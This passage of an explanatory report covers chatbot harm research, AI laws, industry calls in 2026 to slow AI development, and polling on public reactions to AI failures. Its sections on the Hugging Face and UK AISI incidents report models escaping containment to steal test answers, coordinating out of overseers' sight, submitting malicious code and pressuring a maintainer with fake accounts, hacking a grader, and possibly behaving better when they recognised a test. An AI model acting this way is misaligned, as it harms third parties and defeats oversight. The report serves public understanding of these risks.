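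Results for companionship are less encouraging. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when people felt heard. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) ran a longer trial, in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with a companion or playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. In another trial, two weeks of texting a randomly chosen fellow student made new university students less lonely, but texting a supportive chatbot did not.

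Fang and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, studied 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Critics usually cite this finding, but participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may chat more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being because users spend less time with other people. This route to harm is plausible, but a prediction is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

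These trials mostly measured average effects, while the lawsuits concern rare, severe harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of 981 people would have only about a 9% chance of including even one such person. At that rate, 80,000 of 800 million users would be seriously harmed. The trials also provide little evidence about children, because the participants were adults and university students.

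Danish psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, often by reinforcing delusions. These records can't show how common such cases are, because doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots and have probably missed others.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, and noted a lack of systematic studies. That is a fair summary for the average user, but the chat logs and OpenAI's admissions make it likely that chatbots have sometimes made matters worse for people already in crisis. Nobody knows how often this has happened, or how often chatbots have helped such people.

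### New limits on chatbots

Companies were the first to respond. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to models that follow its safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It launched parental controls later that month. Character.AI went further in November and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

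New York's law on AI companions took effect in the same month. Companies must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and must remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. The state can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks the law. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires a crisis procedure. For users known to be minors, it requires reminders to take a break and measures against sexual content. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

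Other proposals would keep children away from some products entirely. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill to bar minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it might amount to a total ban. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal then introduced the GUARD Act, a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors and make companies check every user's age. In January 2026 a California senator proposed a four-year moratorium on toys containing chatbots.

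| Measure | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| Crisis procedures | Documented failures, including OpenAI's admission about long conversations |
| Stricter settings for teenagers | Individual cases, but little research on children |
| Reminders that a chatbot is not human | Mostly precautionary, since most users already know |
| Bans on companions for minors | A few deaths and a plausible mechanism; largely precautionary |
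| Moratorium on chatbot toys | Almost entirely precautionary |

A crisis procedure burdens users very little, so a handful of well-documented failures can justify it. A ban on children's use affects every child who would have used the product harmlessly, so justifying it takes either better evidence or a decision to make companies prove their products are safe. Parents who compare chatbots with medicines want companies to have to prove this.

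### Privacy, speech and lost help

To keep children out, a company has to find out which users are children. OpenAI now estimates ages from how people use ChatGPT, and adults whom it mistakes for minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. Collecting such documents exposes them to theft. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' identity photos, which a contractor held for checking ages. Detecting suicidal thoughts also requires software, and sometimes staff, to examine conversations that users thought were private.

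In the United States, a ban may also conflict with the right to free speech. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because research had linked the games to aggression but had not proved that they caused it. Much of the research on companion chatbots also shows correlation without proving cause. Supporters of age limits can point to the court's 2025 decision to uphold age checks for pornography websites, but chatbots also help with homework, news and medical questions, so a broad restriction would block far more lawful speech.

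Restrictions could also take help away from people who have no other source of it. In a 2025 survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, about 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93% of those found the advice helpful. People can feel helped without getting better, but some of these young people would otherwise have asked nobody. Cutting off existing users is particularly risky, given how Replika's users reacted to losing a companion. Character.AI reduced teenagers' daily chat time in stages before its ban took full effect.

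## Why did AI companies themselves call for a slower pace in 2026?

OpenAI disputes the claims of the families suing it, but it has been more willing to admit the dangers of its unreleased models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. Two months later, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both said the industry should develop AI more slowly.

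### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased one, could exploit known software flaws. Stokel-Walker reports in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the company had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to see everything the models could do. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to get the hidden answers to the test.

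Hugging Face reported a break-in, and the following week, on 21 July, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Nobody stopped the attack for several days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that a group of AI agents had coordinated it on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

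The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. It found no evidence of changes to its public models, though it was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). The break-in was an incident because it harmed a company, but it alarmed people mainly as a near miss, because a stronger model might have done much more damage.

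Many headlines said the system had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, disagreed. He thinks the system cheated to complete a task OpenAI had given it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is fair if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, and points out that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

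Neither of them thinks the models had developed malicious goals of their own. Woodward's reading suggests practical remedies, such as stronger containment and tests that are harder to cheat on. But it is only mildly reassuring, because a model can do serious damage without malice, and any hard task may lead it to cheat. OpenAI's view has moved closer to Hobbhahn's. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the break-in as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had used "misaligned" strategies, ones their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. It calls the break-in the most severe activity of this kind that it has found.

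The same account attributes the attack mainly to the unreleased model, which OpenAI used only for internal research. A law that covered only deployment would therefore not have applied to that model. This supports critics who want governments to regulate development too.

The incident is weaker evidence that existing controls cannot work, because OpenAI had not used all of them. After the break-in, the company said it had begun monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step separately. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, said such oversight should be standard. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that companies had run tests like this for years, but that models had since become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

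### The British government's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar failure the same month. According to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards. It says no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

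The institute then replayed the scenario to measure how often the model attacked. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This makes it less likely that the model attacked because it misunderstood who would suffer. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better partly because they recognised the test.

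### What Amodei proposed

In June 2026, Amodei was already complaining in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were far too slow for the technology. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. In *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*, Ruwitch and Martínez (2026) linked the executives' change of tone to the resignation and the string of security incidents.

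On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. In its full form, which does not yet exist, models would build better successors without human help.

His other reason is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He adds that other companies, including his own, have had similar but less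 severe incidents.

Campaigners had called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks that made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models cheat and deceive, so researchers can study why. He argues that researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even an extra year or two before models became critically powerful.

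His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They need government support for this, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
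3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including on how to check that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Amodei stressed that a slower pace did not mean halting training, and a company could follow his plan and still build much more powerful models.

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and he wants government agencies or licensed testers to examine each model. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the law would let the government block releases and internal training if the risk was unacceptable. It would also require embedded evaluators and a waiting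 period before a much stronger model could help improve later ones, and it would let capabilities advance only if safety kept up.

### Support and opposition

OpenAI had published its own position a few days before Amodei's first essay. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and international agreement on when development should "slow or stop". Altman said AI progress would still be rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that the benefits of pacing outweighed the drawbacks. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, notes that Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also backed Amodei within hours.

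Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join the calls for a slower pace. He said each company was responsible for making its own technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He argued that competition and market forces will push companies to do so, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used for AI, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

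Zuckerberg's argument works best for harms to customers, who can take their business elsewhere. It does not fit the Hugging Face incident well, because the victim was another company and the model mainly responsible was not for sale. In the second essay, Amodei makes the related point that one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others were safe.

President Trump objected that slowing down would help China. This is a serious problem for Amodei's plan. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, but he also says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If American companies alone slowed down by a year or two, they would lose their lead.

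Amodei therefore wants to slow China as well, by blocking its access to advanced chips, semiconductor equipment and foreign data centres. He would also tighten security against the theft of models and try to stop "distillation", in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. The plan depends on those controls working, or on China agreeing to slow down too. There has been some cooperation. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes an incident-reporting hotline that the White House has set up with China.

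Other critics thought the companies were doing too little. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had by early October resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and did slow down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

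Bengio's advice conflicts with Anthropic's founding strategy. Amodei believes that a careful company attracts good recruits and that rivals copy its safety practices to compete for them. If all the safety-minded staff left, the companies would lose that pressure and much of their expertise. But staff who stay also help their employers build more powerful models, and their presence may make a company look safer than it is. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's competitors endorsed some of its proposals, but only after the kind of failure the strategy was supposed to prevent.

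### What the companies did next

In September, OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

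Anthropic let in its first evaluators in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would have employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR has six people there and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. However, Anthropic can remove confidential evidence, and it did so in the first weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up.

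That may well be true, but the assessment was about how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, which is Amodei's first reason for slowing down. Outsiders can read METR's main conclusions on this question but cannot check most of the evidence behind them. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic kept releasing models. On 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's first essay, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Ten days later it sold shares to the public for the first time. Only on 30 November did it announce a set of measures that would slow its own work:

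- It moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest.
- It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better software for detecting misuse.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

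Amodei said no incident had prompted the 14-day delay. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) pointed out that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the delay over time.

How much a waiting period matters depends on how quickly one generation of models follows another. Suppose that a new generation would normally take *T* days and that all work on capabilities stopped during a wait of *w* days. Progress would then slow by *w* ÷ (*T* + *w*):

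| Time per generation without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% slower | 25% slower | 33% slower |
| 60 days | 19% slower | 50% slower | 60% slower |
| 14 days | 50% slower | 81% slower | 87% slower |

These are upper limits, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. If a generation takes about six months, Anthropic's rule will make almost no difference. It would matter much more if AI shortened the cycle to a few weeks, which is the runaway process Amodei fears. But that is also when a company would have the most to gain by abandoning a voluntary rule, and Parekh notes that Amodei calls the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

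### How dangerous were the models?

In an August report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low as of July 2026. METR reviewed that claim on 20 October in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards or training.

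METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR believed that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

People who think the alarm is exaggerated can cite this review, in which an independent evaluator with access to unpublished evidence thought the risk was low. Critics can reply that a model's limited ability is a poor long-term safeguard because companies are working to make models more capable. The review supports Amodei's argument that an equally misaligned but more capable model would be much more dangerous.

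It does not support his timetable. His estimate of 6 to 12 months implies that a swarm could take over the internet between March and September 2027, but no one has shown that this is possible. If no such attack happens by then, he may have been wrong about the models' abilities, or developers may have fixed the misalignment in time.

### Do the warnings serve the companies' interests?

Dave Karpf suspects that commercial motives could help explain the call for a slower pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. It was also preparing to sell shares and talking of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A leading company benefits if a slowdown preserves its lead, and a warning that its product may be dangerously powerful is also a kind of advertisement. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial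 competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't think the people competing should decide how fast development goes.

Some of Anthropic's measures put it at a competitive disadvantage, which is evidence that its concern is sincere. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would give up about half of that lead. The law he proposes would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would burden Anthropic but not small competitors. However, Anthropic announced the delay after its share sale, and investors did not seem to mind, since Parekh reports that its shares were up about 8% in early trading that day.

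Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Huang's company earns more if its customers build faster, and Zuckerberg's competes with the companies that want to slow down. Coxon and Robinson, by contrast, gave up their jobs to issue warnings harsher than their employers'.

The companies' self-interest is a reason to check their claims, some of which are much easier to check than others. The evidence for the Hugging Face incident does not depend on Amodei's honesty, because the victim reported it, OpenAI admitted it and outsiders investigated it. The claim that AI is rapidly accelerating its own development depends far more on evidence the companies control, so people have more reason to be sceptical of it until evaluators can publish what they have seen.

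Amodei accepts part of Karpf's criticism. He wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and his proposed law would let the government overrule Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass.

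## Do failures turn the public against AI?

Most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly before Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026. No single failure explains this view. Overall opinion of AI has barely changed after the best-known incidents, although fear of driverless cars rose sharply after one fatal crash. Experiments show that people often judge a machine's mistake more harshly than a person's, but they also identify conditions in which people judge the machine less harshly.

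### What Americans tell pollsters

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted between 22 and 28 June 2026. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited or more concerned. In response, 52% said they were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021, while 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with different wording and found more negative than positive responses in all of them.

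Wording matters more when pollsters ask about extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" It found 38% of Americans very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. That makes 73% concerned, but people can worry about something that could "potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely. When The Argument, a magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

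Support for slowing AI development is broad. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted companies to be required to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

Fewer people want to stop AI development than to slow it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not halt it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. But the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. Nearly three-quarters of the same people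 supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have agreed with both. Many people who would accept a slowdown will also support a pause if a pollster proposes one.

### Did the failures change opinion?

A pollster has to ask the same question before and after a failure to see whether it changed people's minds. Pew and Quinnipiac repeat some of their questions, and the motoring organisation AAA has asked American drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

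| Question | Before | After | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 38%, December 2022 | 52%, August 2023 | Chatbots spread quickly |
| Same question | 52%, August 2023 | 52%, June 2026 | Cruise crash, lawsuits over chatbot deaths |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | More chatbot lawsuits, growing fear for jobs |
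| Same question | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | Hugging Face break-in, calls for a slower pace |
| Afraid to ride in a self-driving car (AAA) | 63%, late 2017 | 73%, April 2018 | Uber's fatal crash in Tempe |
| Same question | 68%, early 2023 | 66%, early 2024 | Cruise crash |

The whole rise in concern in Pew's surveys took place over eight months in 2022 and 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). ChatGPT had just come out, and no famous accident happened in that time, although prominent researchers warned publicly of extinction. People seem to have reacted more to what the new systems could do than to anything that went wrong.

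The national figure has stayed flat since then because changes among different age groups cancel out. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. Younger adults have also become much more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs, so their pessimism may have little to do with accidents.

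Quinnipiac's question comes closest to testing whether the events of summer 2026 turned the public against AI. Its March poll had 1,397 respondents. If the September sample was about as large, random error could have hidden a rise of two or three points, but hardly more. However, the question was about day-to-day life, which a break-in at an AI company doesn't affect for most people.

A question about human survival is a better test of whether people have become more afraid of losing control. YouGov asked 20,810 adults in 2023 how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the figure has since risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Both groups could read about the same failures,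 so political loyalties probably affected how people interpreted them. Some of the rise came earlier, since YouGov had already found an increase during 2025. YouGov surveys volunteers, which Roser considers too prone to bias, but this is less of a problem for a trend than for a single figure.

Pew ran another survey, of 5,273 adults, in October 2026, after both the break-in and the executives' warnings. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people were worried than before that AI was moving too fast. The failures may have contributed, but the survey also found sharp rises in concern about AI's effects on schools and the environment, which the break-in cannot explain.

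AAA's surveys are the clearest sign that an accident can change opinion. The share of respondents afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose ten points in the few months around the Tempe crash, too much to be sampling error. But the share had been even higher in early 2017, at 78%, than it was after the crash. The Cruise accident did not produce a similar rise, and by early 2025 the share had fallen to 61%.

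### Safety, jobs and other countries

Safety and jobs worry Americans about equally. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

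Fear for jobs has grown quickly. Pew found that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup put the figure at 79% in May 2026, up from 73%. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that more voters in an April Fox News poll said AI hurts privacy (63%) than job creation (56%).

Misuse of AI worries more people than loss of control. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

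Americans are unusually worried about AI by international standards. Pew asked its question about excitement and concern in 25 countries in early 2025. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited. The United States and Italy were highest, at 50%, and South Korea was lowest, at 16%. South Koreans use many of the same chatbots as Americans, so faults in those products cannot explain the threefold gap. In September 2026, after that month's warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising concern in Britain, which is not among the most anxious countries.

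### Dread and unfamiliar risks

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began studying why people are so afraid of some dangers that kill very few people. They asked 40 members of the League of Women Voters and 15 professional risk assessors to rank 30 activities and technologies by how risky they were. The League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts ranked it 20th.

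The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each year. The League members knew that nuclear power killed few people, and their estimate of its deaths in a typical year was the lowest of the 30, but they were thinking about how bad an atypical year could be.

In later studies, people rated up to 81 hazards on characteristics such as whether those exposed had any control. The characteristics tended to fall into two groups. One describes "dread" risks, which are uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfairly distributed. The other describes "unknown" risks, which are new, hard to observe and poorly understood by science. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted the government to regulate it strictly.

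Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that reactions to an accident often bear little relation to the number of victims. A train crash can kill many people without much changing people's opinion of trains, because people understand how trains crash. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can seem like a sign of worse to come. The Hugging Face break-in fits this description well, since it did little known damage but still alarmed the heads of two AI companies.

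The theory is better at predicting which hazards people fear than at predicting who will fear them. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, pointed out that Slovic's team had mostly analysed averages. When he looked at individuals, dread and novelty explained only about a fifth of the differences in how risky they thought something was.

Evidence that dread changes behaviour is mixed too. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because people drove instead of flying. Alejandro López-Rousseau looked for the same effect in Spain after terrorists bombed trains in Madrid in 2004. Spaniards took fewer trains, but they didn't drive more, and he found no increase in road deaths.

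### Losing faith after a mistake

The best-known demonstration of how people react to a machine's errors is *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In the first experiment, participants and a statistical model each predicted how well business students would do, based on the students' applications. Some participants first saw how far off each of the model's predictions was. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own.

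About two-thirds of the people who had not seen the model perform chose to rely on it, compared with only about a quarter of those who had. Rejecting the model was a poor choice, because people's own predictions in the experiments with students had 15–29% more error than the model's. Many participants had even seen the model outperform them. They forgave their own mistakes more readily than the model's.

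Other experiments have found the opposite preference. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them a second estimate and let them revise their guess. Everyone saw the same estimate, but the researchers told some people it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other participants. People moved 45% of the way towards it if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% if they thought people had.

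The two results are compatible, because Logg's participants received advice without seeing any errors. Benedikt Berger and colleagues tested the effect of seeing errors in *Watch Me Improve* (2021). People relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know. After seeing both make errors, they relied less on the algorithm than on the person, but the gap disappeared if the algorithm visibly learned from experience.

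People are also more willing to use a model when they have some control over it. In a second paper, Dietvorst and his colleagues let some people adjust the model's predictions slightly. About three-quarters of them chose to use it, compared with about a third of those who couldn't change its predictions. People seem to want something similar in medicine. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked who should read medical scans if AI proved more accurate than people. Of those polled, 81% chose AI and a human together, 14% only a human and 3% only AI.

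### From one failure to many

Dietvorst's participants lost faith in a model they had watched. A critic who cites one failure against a whole class of systems wants people to also distrust systems they know nothing about. *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), by Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung, found in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants that people generalize more readily from one AI's failure to other AIs than from one person's failure to other people.

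In a typical experiment, participants read that either an algorithm or an official had made a mistake, such as miscalculating someone's disability benefits. They then judged how likely a different algorithm or official was to make a similar mistake. Those who had read about the algorithm were more likely to expect the second one to fail as well. This was because participants thought AI systems were much alike but expected officials to differ from one another, not because they disliked algorithms in general.

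The researchers call this overgeneralising, but they compared reactions to AI with reactions to people, not with how often real systems fail together. If two agencies buy the same software, they may well share a fault, as copies of a model do, and the participants' inference would be sound. It would be much weaker if the agencies had built their systems separately. Few people who read about a failure in the news know whether other agencies use the same software.

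### Who gets the blame in a shared crash?

In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues found that people blamed a human driver more than an automated car when both made mistakes. Participants read about invented crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver controlled the car, and the other could step in to correct an error. Either could be a person or a machine.

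If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. If a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they would have blamed a person in the same role. Awad and his colleagues worry that juries will therefore let manufacturers off too lightly.

The aftermath of the Tempe crash is consistent with that worry. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, despite the faults in its software. Prosecutors did charge the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. But prosecutors apply the law rather than public opinion, and the operator had been watching a television show.

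People judge a crash more harshly when the machine was driving alone. In *Machines versus Humans* (2019), Peng Liu and colleagues gave Chinese participants accounts of a crash that differed only in who had been driving. Participants thought the crash was more serious when a self-driving car had caused it, whether the victim was injured or killed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in 2025 that people were also more willing to hold the maker of a self-driving car liable even when another driver was at fault, partly because they imagined that a better machine would have got out of the way. Companies that keep a person behind the wheel may escape some of the blame that robotaxi companies attract.

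### How much safer must a machine be?

People also want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu and colleagues asked 499 people in the Chinese city of Tianjin whether they would accept various levels of risk from self-driving or human-driven cars. Respondents accepted the two about equally often only when the self-driving cars were four to five times as safe.

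Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan investigated the reasons in three studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021. Many people thought they drove better than average, so a self-driving car that was better than the average driver still seemed to them worse than driving themselves. They also disliked letting an algorithm drive. The researchers tried to reduce both biases, with little success.

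Waymo's cars already meet the safety threshold from the Tianjin survey for injuries, but most American drivers were still afraid to ride in a self-driving car in early 2025. People who state a threshold in a survey may not know when a company has met it, or may not believe the company when it says it has. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

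### Are these reactions mistakes?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when people fear a vivid and terrible outcome, they often react to how bad it would be and ignore how unlikely it is. He calls this "probability neglect". It can push governments to adopt expensive rules against small dangers while larger ones get less attention, so he would give experts considerable influence over regulation.

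Slovic answers that people care about more than the number of deaths. They also ask whether those exposed agreed to the risk, who benefits, and whether anyone will be held accountable. A pedestrian never agreed to share the street with an experimental car, for example, and a Dutch parent could not opt out of a fraud score.

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much consent affects the risks people accept. He compared the risks of activities such as skiing with those of services such as electricity, and concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed his data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on how he had handled the data. Consent matters to people, but nobody has reliably measured how much.

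Accountability matters in medicine as well. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI doing tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and that people largely wanted a human to review its work. Patients can question a doctor or complain about one. A human reviewer can also be blamed for mistakes, but one who has stopped paying attention, as Uber's operator had, does not make anyone safer.

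Dietvorst's participants made a mistake by their own standards, because they wanted to earn money and knew how the model had performed, yet chose the worse predictor. But their behaviour is a poor guide to cases in which nobody has published the failure rate and a single failure may be the best evidence available.

Demanding extra safety is also easier to defend when it protects people who have no choice about the risk. A city can reasonably hold robotaxis to a stricter standard than human drivers to protect pedestrians, provided it considers the people who will be hurt while it waits. A driver who turns down a safer car because she trusts her own driving is wrong about the risk, unless she is much better than average.

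### Worried people keep using AI

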